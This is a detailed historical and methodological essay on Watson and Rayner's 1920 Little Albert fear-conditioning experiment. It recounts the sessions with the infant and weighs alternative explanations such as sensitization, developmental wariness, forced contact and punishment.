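# The Little Albert experiment and what it showed about learned fear

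## Conditioning and the theory of emotion Watson wanted to test

The Little Albert experiment was a study of learned fear in a single infant. John B. Watson, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, and his graduate student Rosalie Rayner published it in February 1920. They showed a white rat to a baby they called "Albert B." and struck a steel bar behind his head when he reached for the rat. They repeated this until he cried and crawled away from the rat even without the noise. He then shrank from a rabbit, a dog and a sealskin coat, and Watson and Rayner (1920), in *Conditioned Emotional Reactions*, concluded that his fear had transferred from the rat to these. James Todd went through 130 introductory psychology textbooks from 1920 to 1989 and found no single experiment mentioned more often, according to Reese (2013), in *Influences of John B. Watson's Behaviorism on Child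 Psychology*.

Watson took conditioning from Russian physiology to test a theory of emotion he had set out three years earlier. It is hard to judge what happened to Albert without knowing something about both the method and the theory.

### Learning by pairing

A dog salivates without training when food touches its tongue. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov found that if a signal such as a ticking metronome regularly came just before the food, the dog eventually salivated at the ticking alone. This is Pavlovian conditioning, and its terms also describe Albert's case. An *unconditioned stimulus* is an event that produces a reaction without prior training, such as the food for the dog or the clang of the hammer on the bar for Albert. A *conditioned stimulus* is a previously neutral thing that the experimenter presents together with the unconditioned stimulus, such as the metronome for the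 dog or the rat for Albert. One presentation of object and noise together is a *pairing* (Watson and Rayner wrote "joint stimulation"). The *conditioned response* is the reaction that the conditioned stimulus produces by itself because of the pairing, so calling Albert's crying a conditioned response implies that the pairing caused it.

A learned reaction usually spreads to similar things that were never part of a pairing. This is called *generalization*, and it is what Watson and Rayner meant by "transfer". A dog trained with one tone will also salivate at neighbouring tones, though less. The reaction usually weakens as the similarity decreases. In *Memories of 100 years of human fear conditioning research*, Vervliet and Boddez describe a 1934 experiment in which the psychologists Bass and Hull touched volunteers on the shoulder and then shocked them on the wrist. Afterwards, touches further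 down the back, toward the calf, drew weaker and weaker electrical responses from the skin.

Conditioned responses also fade. If the metronome keeps ticking and no food comes, the dog salivates less and less, which is called *extinction*. This complicates measuring a learned fear, because the only way to find out whether a child fears the rat by itself is to show him the rat without the noise, and each such test also weakens the fear slightly.

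*Sensitization*, a general rise in reactivity after a fright, can look like conditioning, but it requires no learned link between two stimuli. Someone who has just escaped a car crash may jump when a door slams, although doors had nothing to do with the crash. Similarly, an infant who has heard several hard clangs behind his head may be so on edge that he cries at the next strange thing to come near him. If that thing is a rat, and the one after it a rabbit, an observer will see the same behavior that conditioning followed by generalization would have produced.

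### Why pairing needs a control

To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs a comparison. Reese's general rule is that the comparison condition should contain everything in the experimental condition except the factor under investigation. He also recalls a warning from John Stuart Mill about his "method of difference", in which one changes a single circumstance and credits any new effect to that change. Mill warned that the effect may come from the means used to make the change. This closely fits Albert's case, because pairing a rat with a clang requires making a clang, and clangs frighten babies.

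The remedy is an *unpaired control*. A second infant sees the rat and hears the clang as many times as the first, but always minutes apart. Afterwards both infants see the rat alone. If both cry, the noise caused the crying and the pairing added nothing. If only the first cries, the experimenter can attribute the crying to the pairing. Since one baby may be more timid than another, the comparison needs groups of infants, assigned at random.

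An experimenter can get part of the answer from a single child by using two unfamiliar objects and pairing only one of them with the noise. Harold Jones, a psychologist at Columbia University, added a never-paired stimulus to his conditioning work in 1931. Watson and Rayner had no second infant, but they did hand Albert his wooden blocks between tests. He played with them cheerfully, which Vervliet and Boddez take as a sign that the clanging had not left him chronically anxious. That seems right, but the blocks were apparently a familiar toy, so Harris, in *Whatever Happened to Little Albert?*, does not accept them as a proper test stimulus. After a series of frights, a baby can be wary of live animals and still enjoy playing with his own blocks.

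### Three emotions at birth

Watson declared himself a behaviorist in 1913, but Harris dates his interest in conditioned responses to late 1914, when Watson read a French edition of a book by Vladimir Bekhterev, Pavlov's Russian contemporary. English readers had little of Pavlov's own work beyond one lecture, printed in *The Lancet* in 1906, until a full translation appeared in 1927. In 1916 Watson proposed that conditioning could account for phobias, tics and hysterical symptoms, and in 1917 he and J. J. B. Morgan published a theory of emotion based on it.

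Watson and Morgan had looked for emotional reactions in newborn infants and recognised only three: fear, rage and love. They held that few things set these off at birth. A loud noise or a sudden loss of support caused fear, restraining the infant caused rage, and stroking, patting and rocking caused love. They proposed that everything else that frightens, angers or pleases an adult comes to do so through conditioned reflexes. In their account, a thing that happens to be present when a child is frightened becomes frightening, as do things resembling it, and the emotions combine as their triggers multiply. On this view, ordinary life at home constantly produces such pairings.

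Watson and Rayner give their reasoning in their opening paragraph. If the inborn emotional patterns are so few, some simple method must widen the range of things that can call them out, because otherwise nobody could account for the complexity of adults. They concede that Watson and Morgan had proposed conditioning as that method "without adequate experimental evidence". The argument establishes a need for some kind of learning, and only if the premise about infants holds. It doesn't show that this learning happens by pairing things with a noise or a fall. Children may also learn fear by watching frightened parents and listening to warnings, and in 1937 Cook and Harris got the bodily response to a green light merely by telling people that a shock would follow it.

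Watson set his theory against two others. Edward Thorndike, the leading American student of learning, had published a detailed inventory in 1913 that treated most human emotions as inherited, each with its own situations and responses. Watson admired the system but thought that the child's surroundings produced many of the emotions on the list. He also thought that listing emotions was the wrong task, and that a psychologist who understood an emotion should be able to produce it and then remove it. Watson believed Sigmund Freud had made the opposite mistake by deriving every emotion from sex. In Freud's account, for example, fear might grow out of dread that a loved person would disappear. Watson called the sexual root "love" and treated fear as equally basic. Watson and Rayner joked at the end of their paper that future Freudians would trace Albert's fear of a sealskin coat to a dream with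 a sexual meaning, when it really came from the noise of a struck steel bar.

Watson attributed some behavior to heredity, though less than Thorndike did, and some other behaviorists criticized him for it. The Chinese psychologist Kuo Zing-Yang said there were only "one and a half true behaviorists" in the world and counted Watson as the half.

Later investigators had trouble confirming Watson's premise about newborns' inborn reactions, as Reese describes in detail. Pratt, Nelson and Sun (1930) pressed infants' arms against their bodies in 358 trials with 66 babies up to three weeks old. They saw no reaction in 58 per cent of the trials, although Watson had said that almost any child would fly into a rage. Irwin (1932) found that loud sounds and short drops startled newborns but almost never made them cry. Reese objects that these studies did not closely replicate Watson's tests. Irwin used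 a low, pure tone, and Watson had said that pure tones were not very effective. Another critic, Taylor, held the arms for 20 seconds, where Watson recommended a full minute. These objections are fair, but they also show how much the supposedly inborn reactions depended on the exact stimulus. Albert did not fit the premise well either. When he was about nine months old, Watson and Rayner repeatedly tried and failed to frighten him by dropping him and jerking his blanket. The noise did frighten him, but he cried only at the third blow.

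The doubt about inborn reactions matters less for the experiment than for the theory. The noise upset Albert, so it could serve as the unconditioned stimulus even if it doesn't upset every newborn. But the doubt calls into question Watson's generalization from Albert to everyone else, that adult emotional life consists of three inborn reactions plus conditioning.

### Emotion as a pattern of reaction

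Watson's use of the word "fear" follows from his view of psychology. *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it* (Watson, 1913) described psychology as a branch of natural science that aims to predict and control behavior and has no essential need of introspection. Introspection was then the standard laboratory method, in which trained observers looked at shades of grey, for example, and reported the elements of their experience. Watson complained that when two laboratories disagreed, each could always blame the other's observers for lack of training, and he wanted facts that any bystander could check.

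He therefore defined an emotion as a set of stimuli that arouses a set of bodily responses. These include movements of the eyes, limbs and trunk, but Watson thought they occurred mainly in the inner organs and glands. He and Morgan used the ordinary names for the three reactions with some reluctance, and said they would as soon call them X, Y and Z. Fear, in this sense, is what Albert did when the bar rang. He started violently, caught his breath, threw up his arms and eventually cried.

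If emotion lies mainly in the inner organs, as the definition holds, then notes and film of a crying baby leave out most of it. Watson knew how to record pulse, breathing and the electrical response of the skin, and had done so in earlier conditioning work, but he and Rayner relied on what they could see. Watching an infant can miss conditioned responses. In 1927 Jones reported that three infants had acquired conditioned skin responses while their outward behavior showed no sign of conditioning.

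The other difficulty is what makes the reaction to the rat *fear*. Reese points out that if an emotion is a combination of stimulus and response, nobody can identify it without observing both. He uses the point against Mandel Sherman, who found in 1927 that observers named infants' emotions far more accurately when they could see the cause of the distress. Sherman concluded that infants' reactions were not specific to one emotion or another. Reese replies that Sherman should have asked the observers to describe the responses, not name the emotions. He may be right, but his reply creates a problem for the Albert study, because there the stimulus has changed. A rat is not on Watson's list of inborn triggers for fear, so only the look of the response remains to show that Albert was afraid and not, for instance, angry or overwrought. Watson allowed in 1930 that the three patterns are "at first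 quite indefinite".

Many psychologists thought that Watson's definition missed the most important part of fear, how it feels. Floyd Allport (1924), a behaviorist of sorts, kept feeling in his account in *Social Psychology*, where he held that fear is unpleasant because of signals that return from the body as it tries to get away. Duffy (1934), in *Emotion*, asked which disturbances of the inner organs should count as emotional and how they differ from those of indigestion. Hebb (1946), in *Emotion in Man and Animal*, agreed with Watson that "emotion" should not refer to a conscious event, but he also rejected using it for a pattern of movements or glandular activity. He defined emotion as a state of the nervous system that an observer infers from behavior and that makes some kinds of behavior more likely. On Hebb's definition, Albert's tears are evidence of his fear, whereas Watson considered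 them part of it.

The dispute has continued, and Gendron and Barrett (2009), in *Reconstructing the Past*, count Watson among the writers who spelled out the "basic emotion" view, on which each emotion is a distinct biological kind with its own triggers and pattern of response. They favour a different tradition, in which people construct emotions from more general ingredients such as bodily sensation and memory, and they stress that two instances of fear may look nothing alike. They object that definitions like Watson's make emotion disappear by calling it something else. Watson's definition was at least usable with an eleven-month-old baby, who cannot report a feeling. By that definition, however, the experiment is about crying, flinching and crawling away, and any claim about what Albert felt needs a further argument.

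### A prediction in advance

In May 1919, nine months before the Albert report appeared, Watson applied the theory to children's fear of animals in a treatise on emotion. He thought that infants have no natural fear of animals. But once a single animal has frightened a child, he wrote, "any moving furry animal thereafter may arouse" that fear. Harris, who quotes the passage, traces the claim to one child whom Watson had seen frightened by a dog.

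Watson deserves credit for publishing this prediction before the experiment, since an infant who feared the rat but went on stroking rabbits would have embarrassed him. The prediction is loose, though, because the word "may" allows for a child who fears some furry animals and not others, and Watson did not say how strongly the fear should spread or how similar the second animal had to be to the first. It also covers only part of what he and Rayner went on to test, since a sealskin coat and a packet of cotton wool do not move. Watson also helped judge whether Albert shrank from the rabbit, having already said in print that he probably would.

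## What was done to Albert, session by session

Watson had based his prediction about furry animals on one child who happened to meet a dog. With Albert, he and Rayner deliberately frightened the baby and wrote down what he did on each trial. These laboratory notes fill about half of their fourteen-page paper and, apart from a short film, are the only direct record of how Albert reacted.

Watson and Rayner asked four questions. Could they make an infant fear an animal, such as a white rat, by showing it to him and striking a steel bar at the same moment? If so, would the fear transfer to other animals or objects? What effect would time have on it? And if it had not died out after a reasonable period, how could they remove it in the laboratory? By the time Albert left the hospital, they had run tests on the first three questions but had not tried to remove the fear.

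### Albert and why they chose him

Albert's mother was a wet nurse, a woman who breastfeeds other women's babies, at the Harriet Lane Home for Invalid Children, a children's hospital at Johns Hopkins. He had lived in the hospital almost from birth. Historians disagree about which wet nurse's son he was. Watson and Rayner reported that he had always been healthy and was one of the best developed babies ever to come to the hospital, weighing twenty-one pounds at nine months. *Studies in Infant Psychology*, their December 1921 retelling of the experiment, published after they had married, gives the same weight at eleven months.

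Watson and Rayner described Albert as "stolid and unemotional". Neither his mother nor the hospital attendants had ever seen him afraid or in a rage, and he practically never cried. The researchers said this steadiness was one of their main reasons for using him, since they felt they could do such a child "relatively little harm".

Watson and Rayner hesitated because they thought that deliberately frightening a child carried a certain responsibility. They went ahead, "comforting ourselves" that Albert would learn such fears anyway once he left the nursery for home. That reasoning assumed the theory they were about to test. They showed less concern in 1921, when Watson and Watson wrote that "sentimentalists" who visited the laboratory sometimes thought the work was hard on the infants, and replied that probably none of the tests was more strenuous than a morning bath. That may be true of the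 grasping and reaching tests that fill most of their article, but it is hard to believe of the hammer noise used to frighten Albert.

Albert was also nearby. Beck, Levinson and Irons (2009) point out in *Finding Little Albert* that Watson's laboratory was in the Phipps Clinic, next door to the Harriet Lane Home, and that a corridor joined the two buildings, so babies didn't have to be carried outside in winter. In January 1920, Watson complained to the university's president that paying mothers a dollar a visit was straining his budget. Albert's mother may have received this money, though no record of it survives.

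The paper gives Albert's age at each session but no dates. Beck and colleagues estimated the dates from Watson's letters about buying film, which the university agreed to fund on 19 November 1919. They put the first session between 28 November and 12 December 1919 and the last between 23 March and 6 April 1920. If they are right, the journal's February 1920 issue came out months late, since it contains the results of the last session. Watson edited the journal and was restarting it after the war, so a delay is plausible.

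### The sessions and the number of pairings

Watson and Rayner reported on Albert at six ages. At one of those ages they tested him in two rooms on the same day, and the table lists each room separately.

| Albert's age | Objects shown | Pairings with the noise | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months 26 days | Rat, rabbit, dog, monkey, masks, cotton wool, burning newspaper; then the noise by itself, three times | None | Handled most of the objects without fear; cried at the third blow |
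| 11 months 3 days | Rat | 2 with the rat | Jumped and fell forward both times; whimpered the second time |
| 11 months 10 days | Rat, blocks | 5 with the rat | Hesitant at first; by the end cried at the rat alone and crawled away |
| 11 months 15 days | Rat, rabbit, dog, sealskin coat, cotton wool, three adults' hair, Santa Claus mask, blocks | None | Crawled away from the rat; cried at the rabbit, dog and coat; avoided the mask and Watson's hair; milder reaction to the cotton wool; played with the blocks and the other adults' hair |
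| 11 months 20 days, small room | Rat, rabbit, dog, blocks | 1 each with the rat, the rabbit and the dog | Leaned away and whimpered but did not cry; gurgled once while avoiding the rat |
| 11 months 20 days, lecture room | Rat, rabbit, dog, blocks | 1 with the rat | Weak reactions to the rat and rabbit, stronger after the pairing; cried at the dog |
| 12 months 21 days | Mask, coat, rat, rabbit, dog, blocks | None | Fretted at the rat; cried at the mask, coat, rabbit and dog; also touched the rabbit of his own accord |

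Albert had seven pairings of the rat with the noise before the first test of transfer and nine in all, plus one pairing with the rabbit and one with the dog. The notes record fourteen blows on the bar, including the three in the first session. They also record that he saw the rat without the noise thirteen times after the pairings began, more often than with it.

The paper gives only the figure of seven, so readers have to find the last two rat pairings in the notes for 11 months 20 days. These are easy to overlook, and *Correcting the Record on Watson, Rayner, and Little Albert*, by Powell, Digdon and colleagues, mentions only the rabbit and the dog in its outline of that day's conditioning. Harris includes both rat pairings, and his count agrees with the notes.

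### Before the pairings began

When Albert was about nine months old, Watson and Rayner gave him a set of tests that they routinely gave to infants. They suddenly showed him one thing after another, most of which he had never seen before, and he usually reached out and handled it. They filmed the tests, and Beck and colleagues, who worked from a copy of the film, describe him as curious about a monkey and a fire and never afraid.

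Other infants in the hospital had behaved in much the same way. Watson and Watson describe six or seven children, aged from about four months to a year, who had never left the hospital buildings or seen an animal. One girl of 165 days reached with both hands for a purring black cat and tried to put a rabbit's ear in her mouth, but paid little attention to the white rat. The tests also included a small bonfire in a dark room and a visit to the zoo, and Watson and Watson report that no child showed any fear.

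Watson and Rayner tested Albert's reaction to a loud noise on the same day as his first tests. They hung a bar behind him, four feet long and three quarters of an inch thick. One experimenter moved her hand to draw his eyes while the other struck the bar with a hammer. He burst into a crying fit at the third blow, so they could use the noise as their unconditioned stimulus. Their two accounts of this day do not quite agree. In 1920 they reported that removing his support had no effect on him, but in 1921 they listed it among the things he feared. They also wrote in 1921 that he crawled away from the third blow, which they had not mentioned in 1920.

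More than two months then passed before Watson and Rayner paired the noise with anything. Beck and colleagues could not explain the wait, since the university's Christmas holiday covered less than two weeks of it. Many later writers overlook this gap and say Albert was nine months old when the conditioning began. *Ecological analysis of Pavlovian fear conditioning in rats* (Zambetti, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) refers to rapid fear learning in "9-month-old 'Little Albert'", and the review *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* gives the same age. The mistake is understandable, because Watson and Rayner introduce their four questions by saying that the noise lets them test "at nine months of age". But in the next paragraph they say that they did not begin the work until Albert was eleven months and three days old.

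The interval matters because an infant who calmly handled a rat at nine months might have grown wary of it by eleven months through normal development, without any noise. To check for this, Watson and Rayner repeated all the regular emotional tests before the first pairing and saw no sign of fear.

### Seven pairings with the rat

When Albert was 11 months and 3 days old, Watson and Rayner took the white rat out of a basket and presented it to him. He reached for it with his left hand, and as he touched it, one of them struck the bar immediately behind his head. He jumped violently and fell forward with his face in the mattress, but did not cry. He then reached with his right hand, and they struck the bar again as he touched the rat. He jumped and fell forward again, and this time began to whimper. They waited a week before continuing, "in order not to disturb the child too seriously".

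When Albert was 11 months 10 days old, Watson and Rayner began by showing him the rat without the noise. He stared at it but did not reach for it. When they moved it closer, he put out his right hand tentatively, and when the rat nosed his left hand, he pulled the hand away. He started to reach for its head with a forefinger but stopped before touching it. They concluded that the previous week's two pairings of the rat with the noise "were not without effect".

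Then they gave him his wooden blocks to see whether he had become wary of them too. He picked them up, dropped them and pounded them. For the rest of the experiment they used the blocks to calm him and to check his general state, and kept them out of sight during the pairings.

Three pairings followed. At the first, Albert gave a start and fell over to his right side. At the next two he fell the same way and kept his head turned from the rat. He did not cry at any of the three. When they showed him the rat alone, he puckered his face, whimpered and drew back sharply to the left. After two more pairings, the second of which made him cry, they showed him the rat alone again. He began to cry the instant he saw it, then turned, fell over, got up on all fours and crawled off "so rapidly that he was caught with difficulty" before he reached the edge of the table.

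This is the strongest reaction to the rat in the notes. Watson and Rayner considered it as convincing a case of conditioned fear as anyone could have pictured in theory. They thought a louder or more complex clang might have required fewer pairings. By 1921, Watson and Watson were suggesting that one or two might have been enough with such a sound and a more delicate child.

The timing of the noise varied. In the first session it came as Albert touched the rat. The notes for the second session mostly record only "joint stimulation", without the timing. Later it came once as an experimenter placed the rat on his hand and once as the rat appeared, so Albert was sometimes reaching for the rat when he heard the noise and sometimes only looking at it.

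### Rabbit, dog, coat and mask

Five days later, at 11 months 15 days, Albert came back to the same room, and nobody struck the bar. He played with his blocks, whimpered at the rat, and played again. When he saw the rat a second time, he scurried away on all fours. Watson and Rayner took his ease with the blocks as evidence that the fear had not spread to the room or the table, and his reaction to the rat as evidence that it had lasted through the five days.

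They then put a rabbit on the mattress in front of him. He leaned as far away as he could, whimpered and burst into tears. When they put the rabbit against him, he buried his face in the mattress and then crawled off crying. After a pause they gave him his blocks, and he raised them over his head and slammed them down. Four observers agreed that he had never played so energetically.

The dog upset him less. He shrank back when he saw it but grew quiet as soon as it left his field of vision, and he cried only after the experimenters made it approach his head while he was lying down. The sealskin coat made him fret at once, and when they laid it close beside him, he cried and tried to crawl away. *Nabywanie reakcji emocjonalnych* (Bąbel, Bajcar and Ziółkowska, 2013), a Polish reconstruction of the experiment, describes the rabbit as dark grey or brown and the coat as black, so neither was white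 like the rat.

Albert reacted more mildly to cotton wool. It came in a paper package with the wool showing at the ends, and he kicked it off his feet. When someone laid his hand on the wool, he pulled it back, but without the shock he had shown at the animals and the coat. He then played with the paper while avoiding the wool, and gradually became less wary of the wool.

The last two tests of the day used hair. Watson put his head down "just in play" to see whether Albert would touch it, and Albert was "completely negative". When two other observers did the same, he immediately began to play with their hair. Watson then showed him a Santa Claus mask, which he strongly avoided. Watson and Watson add that he had played with this mask on every earlier occasion.

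### New pairings and a change of room

At 11 months 20 days, Albert drew his whole body back from the rat but did not cry, and Watson and Rayner judged the reaction much less marked than the week before. To "freshen up" the fear, they paired the rat with the loud noise again. Albert reacted violently, then fell away from the rat when he saw it alone. The next time they showed it to him, he fell over, got up on all fours and started to crawl off. "Strange to say", they wrote, he began to "gurgle and coo" as he went, even while leaning far over to avoid the animal.

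Every test so far had taken place on a mattress on a table in a small, well-lit dark-room. Watson and Rayner now wanted to see whether the fear would appear in a very different setting. Before moving Albert, they paired the noise with the rabbit and with the dog for the first time. The rabbit sat on his knees until he began to feel its fur with his forefingers, and then they struck the bar. When he saw the rabbit alone again, he leaned away and whimpered, and on one showing he held his hands high though he plainly wanted to touch it. He whimpered at the dog before its pairing and reacted violently during it. From then on, his reaction to either animal could come from its own pairing with the noise as well as from fear transferred from the rat.

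They then carried him straight to the laboratory's large lecture room and put him on a table under the skylight, with four people present. Albert showed no sudden fear of the rat and only held his hands up and away from it. His fear of the rabbit was slight. He cried at the dog and kept whimpering for as long as it was there. Harris describes his reactions to all three animals in the new room as slight, but that does not fit his reaction to the dog.

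When Albert again responded only weakly to the rat, Watson and Rayner showed it to him while striking the bar once more. He jumped violently but did not cry. The next time he saw the rat alone, he did not react until they moved it closer, and then he drew back and whimpered. The time after that, he whimpered and pulled away strongly. When they showed him the rabbit, he now fell over backward and someone had to catch him.

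The dog came last. Albert held his hands over his head and caught his breath without crying. The dog, silent until then, barked loudly three times about six inches from his face. He fell over and wailed until they took the dog away. Watson and Rayner reported that the barking also produced "a marked fear response in the adult observers".

### A month later

Albert would soon leave the hospital, so Watson and Rayner could wait no more than a month to test how time affected his learned fear. They count thirty-one days without emotional tests, while Powell and colleagues count thirty days between the two sessions. During that month Albert kept his usual nursery routine and came to the laboratory every week for tests of handedness, imitation and general development. In the usual handedness test, as Watson and Watson describe it, the experimenter slowly held out a stick of peppermint candy or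 a candle and noted which hand the infant reached with.

At 12 months 21 days the fear tests resumed with the Santa Claus mask. Albert drew back, gurgled, and slapped at the mask without touching it. The experimenters forced his hand onto it three times. He whimpered and cried each time, and finally he cried at the mere sight of it. He also shrank from the sealskin coat, then reached toward it with his left hand but stopped before touching it. When he accidentally touched it, he cried at once and began nodding his head in a way they had not seen before. When they laid the coat in his lap, he pushed at it with his feet but never with his hands.

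In the final session, Albert sat very still and watched the rat as he let it crawl toward him. When it touched his hand, he pulled the hand back and leaned away. He fretted when the rat was placed on his arm, and he covered his eyes with both hands when the experimenters let it crawl against his chest. They recorded no crying in this session, though he had earlier crawled away from the rat toward the edge of the table.

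Albert's reaction to the rabbit was the most mixed. At first he did not avoid it. Then he puckered his face, nodded, pushed it off with his feet and wailed "da da". After about a minute he reached out slowly, touched its ear and then handled it. When the experimenters put the rabbit back in his lap, he fretted, and when he touched it again he shuddered and withdrew. An experimenter took Albert's left hand and laid it on the rabbit's back. He pulled it away and began to suck his thumb. When they put the rabbit in his lap again, he cried and hid his face. He also cried at the dog, this time without falling over backward.

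Whenever Albert was near tears he put his thumb in his mouth, and the frightening objects then had no effect on him. During the filming at the end of the month, the experimenters had to take the thumb out "again and again" before they could get the conditioned response. Offering him his blocks also stopped the sucking at once. Watson and Rayner explained the effect with their theory of three emotions, in which stimulating the lips belongs to "love" and an infant under the influence of love stimuli does not respond to other stimuli. They had lightly restrained newborns' arms and seen the babies stop crying as soon as a finger got into the mouth. They suggested that such sucking might be better understood as a way of blocking fear and distress than as the pursuit of pleasure, as Freud saw it.

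### Their conclusions and the methods they never tried

Watson and Rayner concluded that transfer does take place, and that a single conditioned fear may lead to a very large number of transfers, though they could not test them all. They also wrote that the experiments "would seem to show conclusively" that both the direct and the transferred reactions last longer than a month, with some loss of intensity. They attributed the loss to Albert's temperament and thought a less stable child would probably have kept his fears unchanged. Whether the notes support even their conclusion about transfer has been disputed ever since.

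Watson and Rayner believed that such reactions last far longer than a month and "persist and modify personality throughout life". They also thought that many adult phobias are probably conditioned fears, either direct or transferred. In the next paragraph they conceded that their belief in indefinite persistence was "possibly not very well grounded". At the end of the paper they allowed that perhaps only "constitutionally inferior" people keep their early conditioned responses. This is hard to reconcile with their expectation that Albert's fears would last, since they had chosen him for his stability.

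Albert left the hospital on the day of the final tests, so Watson and Rayner wrote that they had no chance to develop a way of removing his fears. Among the four methods they would have tried, the first was extinction, which meant constantly confronting him with the things he feared in the hope that he would get used to them. The next two used conditioning in reverse, pairing the feared object with something pleasant. One paired it with stimulation of the child's erogenous zones, so that love might displace fear. The other paired it with candy or other food, given just as the animal appeared, and they noted that this would require controlling the child's diet.

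The fourth method was to build up "constructive" activity around the object by letting the child imitate someone handling it and by guiding his hand through the movements. Watson and Rayner thought this promising because children of Albert's age readily imitate others. Bąbel and colleagues point out that a few years later the psychologist Mary Cover Jones tried three of the four methods, all except the one involving erogenous zones, on another frightened boy.

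## Whether the notes and the film show a learned fear

Watson and Rayner claimed that Albert had learned to fear the rat and that his fear had spread to other furry things. These claims need separate evidence, because Albert could have learned to fear only the rat, or he could have cried at the rabbit without having learned anything about the rat. Watson and Rayner published their notes trial by trial, so readers can check both claims. The notes support the claim about the rat better than the claim that the fear spread.

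### The rat

At the start of the session when Albert was 11 months 10 days old, he hesitated to touch the rat. After three pairings with the noise he whimpered and drew back from it, and after two more he cried as soon as he saw it and crawled toward the edge of the table. Watson and Rayner based their conclusion on this last reaction. Such a large change within one session does look like learning.

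The notes record Albert's reaction to the rat alone immediately after the fifth pairing of the day, when he started violently and cried. Watson and Rayner did not write down how long they waited between the two, or whether he had stopped crying. They often gave him his blocks to quiet him, but the notes for this session do not show when they did so after the first test, so nobody can tell whether he was calm when the rat reappeared. If he was still upset by the noise, he may have cried at whatever he saw next.

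Better evidence comes from moments when nobody had just struck the bar, such as the start of that same session. A week had passed since the last clang, and Albert had handled the rat before without any sign of fear, but he reached for it, stopped and pulled his finger back. When he was given his blocks immediately afterwards, he pounded them as usual.

The start of the session at 11 months 15 days is even stronger evidence of a learned fear. Albert had not heard the clang for five days. Watson and Rayner gave him the blocks, the rat, the blocks, the rat and the blocks again. He played happily with the blocks all three times, but he whimpered at the rat the first time and scurried away from it the second. His mood changed at all four switches between the blocks and the rat, which would need another explanation if he had learned nothing.

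Albert's reactions grew weaker and more mixed in the later trials. Harris reviewed these trials and found little evidence that Albert had a phobia of rats, or even that animals consistently frightened him. At 11 months 20 days, minutes after a fresh pairing with the noise, Albert gurgled and cooed as he crawled away. In the last session he let the rat come toward him and pulled back only when it touched his hand. In *Little Albert*, Fridlund, Beck and colleagues (2012) consider this inconsistent with phobic avoidance, because a child with a phobia would try to escape before the animal reached him. They suspected poor eyesight, as part of a disputed argument that Albert was neurologically impaired. A child who had mostly stopped fearing the rat but disliked its touch would have behaved the same way.

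Defenders of the experiment could appeal to the two-factor theory of phobias, which holds that a person acquires a fear by conditioning and then keeps avoiding the feared thing because each escape brings relief. Albert would then have looked calm because leaning away from the rat relieved his fear. Harris replies that Albert did not avoid the animals consistently, since in the last session he reached out to the rabbit, touched its ear and handled it.

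Albert may have learned a fear at 11 months 10 days even though his reactions were weak a month later. By the end of that day he had seen the rat ten times since the pairings began, seven of them with the noise. He then saw it twelve more times, only two of them with the noise. This is close to an extinction procedure, and Harris suggests that the mixture of paired and unpaired showings may explain why Albert's reactions were weak. The later sessions are mainly evidence against Watson and Rayner's belief that such fears last for life. Harris points out in *Letting Go of Little Albert* that their own report suggested a passing fear.

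### Sensitization

The clanging might simply have made Albert jumpy, so that he shrank from the rat without connecting it with the noise. Modern laboratories face the same problem, which researchers often call pseudoconditioning. *Indirectly acquired fear memories have distinct, sex-specific molecular signatures* (2024) describes rats that had been present while another rat went through fear training with a sound. When these observers later heard the sound, they froze, which is how rats usually show fear. But rats that had merely heard the sound, with no other rat present and no shock, froze about as much. With six males in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference. Without the second group, the researchers might have credited all the freezing to what the observers had witnessed.

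A sequence in the lecture room at 11 months 20 days fits sensitization well. Albert's first reaction to the rabbit was slight. Watson and Rayner then struck the bar once while showing him the rat, and when the rabbit came back he whimpered, held his arms high and fell over backward. Nobody had paired the rabbit with the noise in between. Watson and Rayner could argue that the noise had revived his fear of the rat, which then spread to the rabbit, but it might also have made him more nervous of any animal.

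The main evidence against sensitization is that Albert never balked at his blocks, even soon after a clang. But they were familiar toys, and Bąbel and colleagues describe latent inhibition, a later finding that people and animals are slow to learn to fear something they have often met without harm. Their example is a child who has known many friendly dogs and does not develop a lasting fear after one bites him. Albert's blocks were therefore among the things least likely to frighten him, even if the noise had sensitized him.

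Sensitization is hardest to reconcile with the session at 11 months 15 days. Albert had last heard the noise five days earlier, and he laughed as he played with his blocks between showings of the rat. His nervousness would have had to last five days and then appear only when an animal was in front of him. That is possible if the noise had made him wary of live animals in general. He would then have learned a fear, but a less specific one than a fear of the rat.

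### Age, forced contact and the thumb

Many infants become warier of strange things in the second half of their first year. William Goldie, a pediatric neurologist who examined the film for Fridlund and colleagues, expected a healthy nine-month-old to be both anxious and curious about unfamiliar animals. It bothered him that Albert showed no anxiety at that age. If Goldie is right about ordinary infants, many twelve-month-olds would reach for a rabbit, shudder and draw back roughly as Albert did, without ever having heard a hammer.

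Growing older is a poor explanation for the change in Albert's behavior during the early sessions. Watson and Rayner saw no fear when they repeated their tests just before the first pairing, but a week later he hesitated at the rat. Age is unlikely to have made him wary in exactly that week. It could more plausibly explain his behavior in the last session, seven weeks after the first pairing, when no infant of the same age was available for comparison.

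Some of Albert's distress also came after the experimenters forced him into contact with the test objects. In the last session they forced his hand onto the Santa Claus mask three times, laid the coat in his lap, put the rat on his arm and kept returning the rabbit to his lap. At first he drew back from the mask, gurgled and slapped at it. He cried only after they forced his hand onto it, and eventually he cried just at the sight of it. He may have learned in those few minutes that the mask meant someone would grab his hand. Forced contact does not explain all of his distress, because at 11 months 15 days he burst into tears at the rabbit before it touched him.

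The thumb-sucking raises a similar problem. Watson and Rayner had to take Albert's thumb out of his mouth "again and again" during filming before he would react, and Simply Psychology's *Little Albert Experiment (Watson & Rayner)* puts the number at more than thirty. A baby who finds comfort may still have been frightened, so it is doubtful that this shows his fear was weak, as critics have argued. But pulling a thumb out of a tired baby's mouth can make him cry even when there is no rat, and Watson himself held that restraining an infant's movements produces rage. The filmed "conditioned response" therefore came just after an adult had done something likely to upset him.

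### Punishment for reaching

In the first session the noise came each time Albert's hand touched the rat, so he may have learned that reaching for the rat brought the noise. This would be instrumental conditioning, in which a consequence depends on what the learner does. Psychologists call it punishment when an unpleasant consequence makes the learner repeat an action less often. In Pavlovian conditioning, the noise would have come with the rat whatever Albert did.

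Harris discusses this interpretation in a footnote and traces it to a 1966 symposium paper by R. M. Church on the role of fear in punishment. The interpretation explains why Albert became reluctant to touch the animals without assuming that he was afraid of them. *Behaviour Therapy and Behaviour Modification Background and Development* (2018) presents the experiment as the main model of classical, or Pavlovian, conditioning, but states that the noise followed each time Albert touched the rat, which, taken literally, describes punishment.

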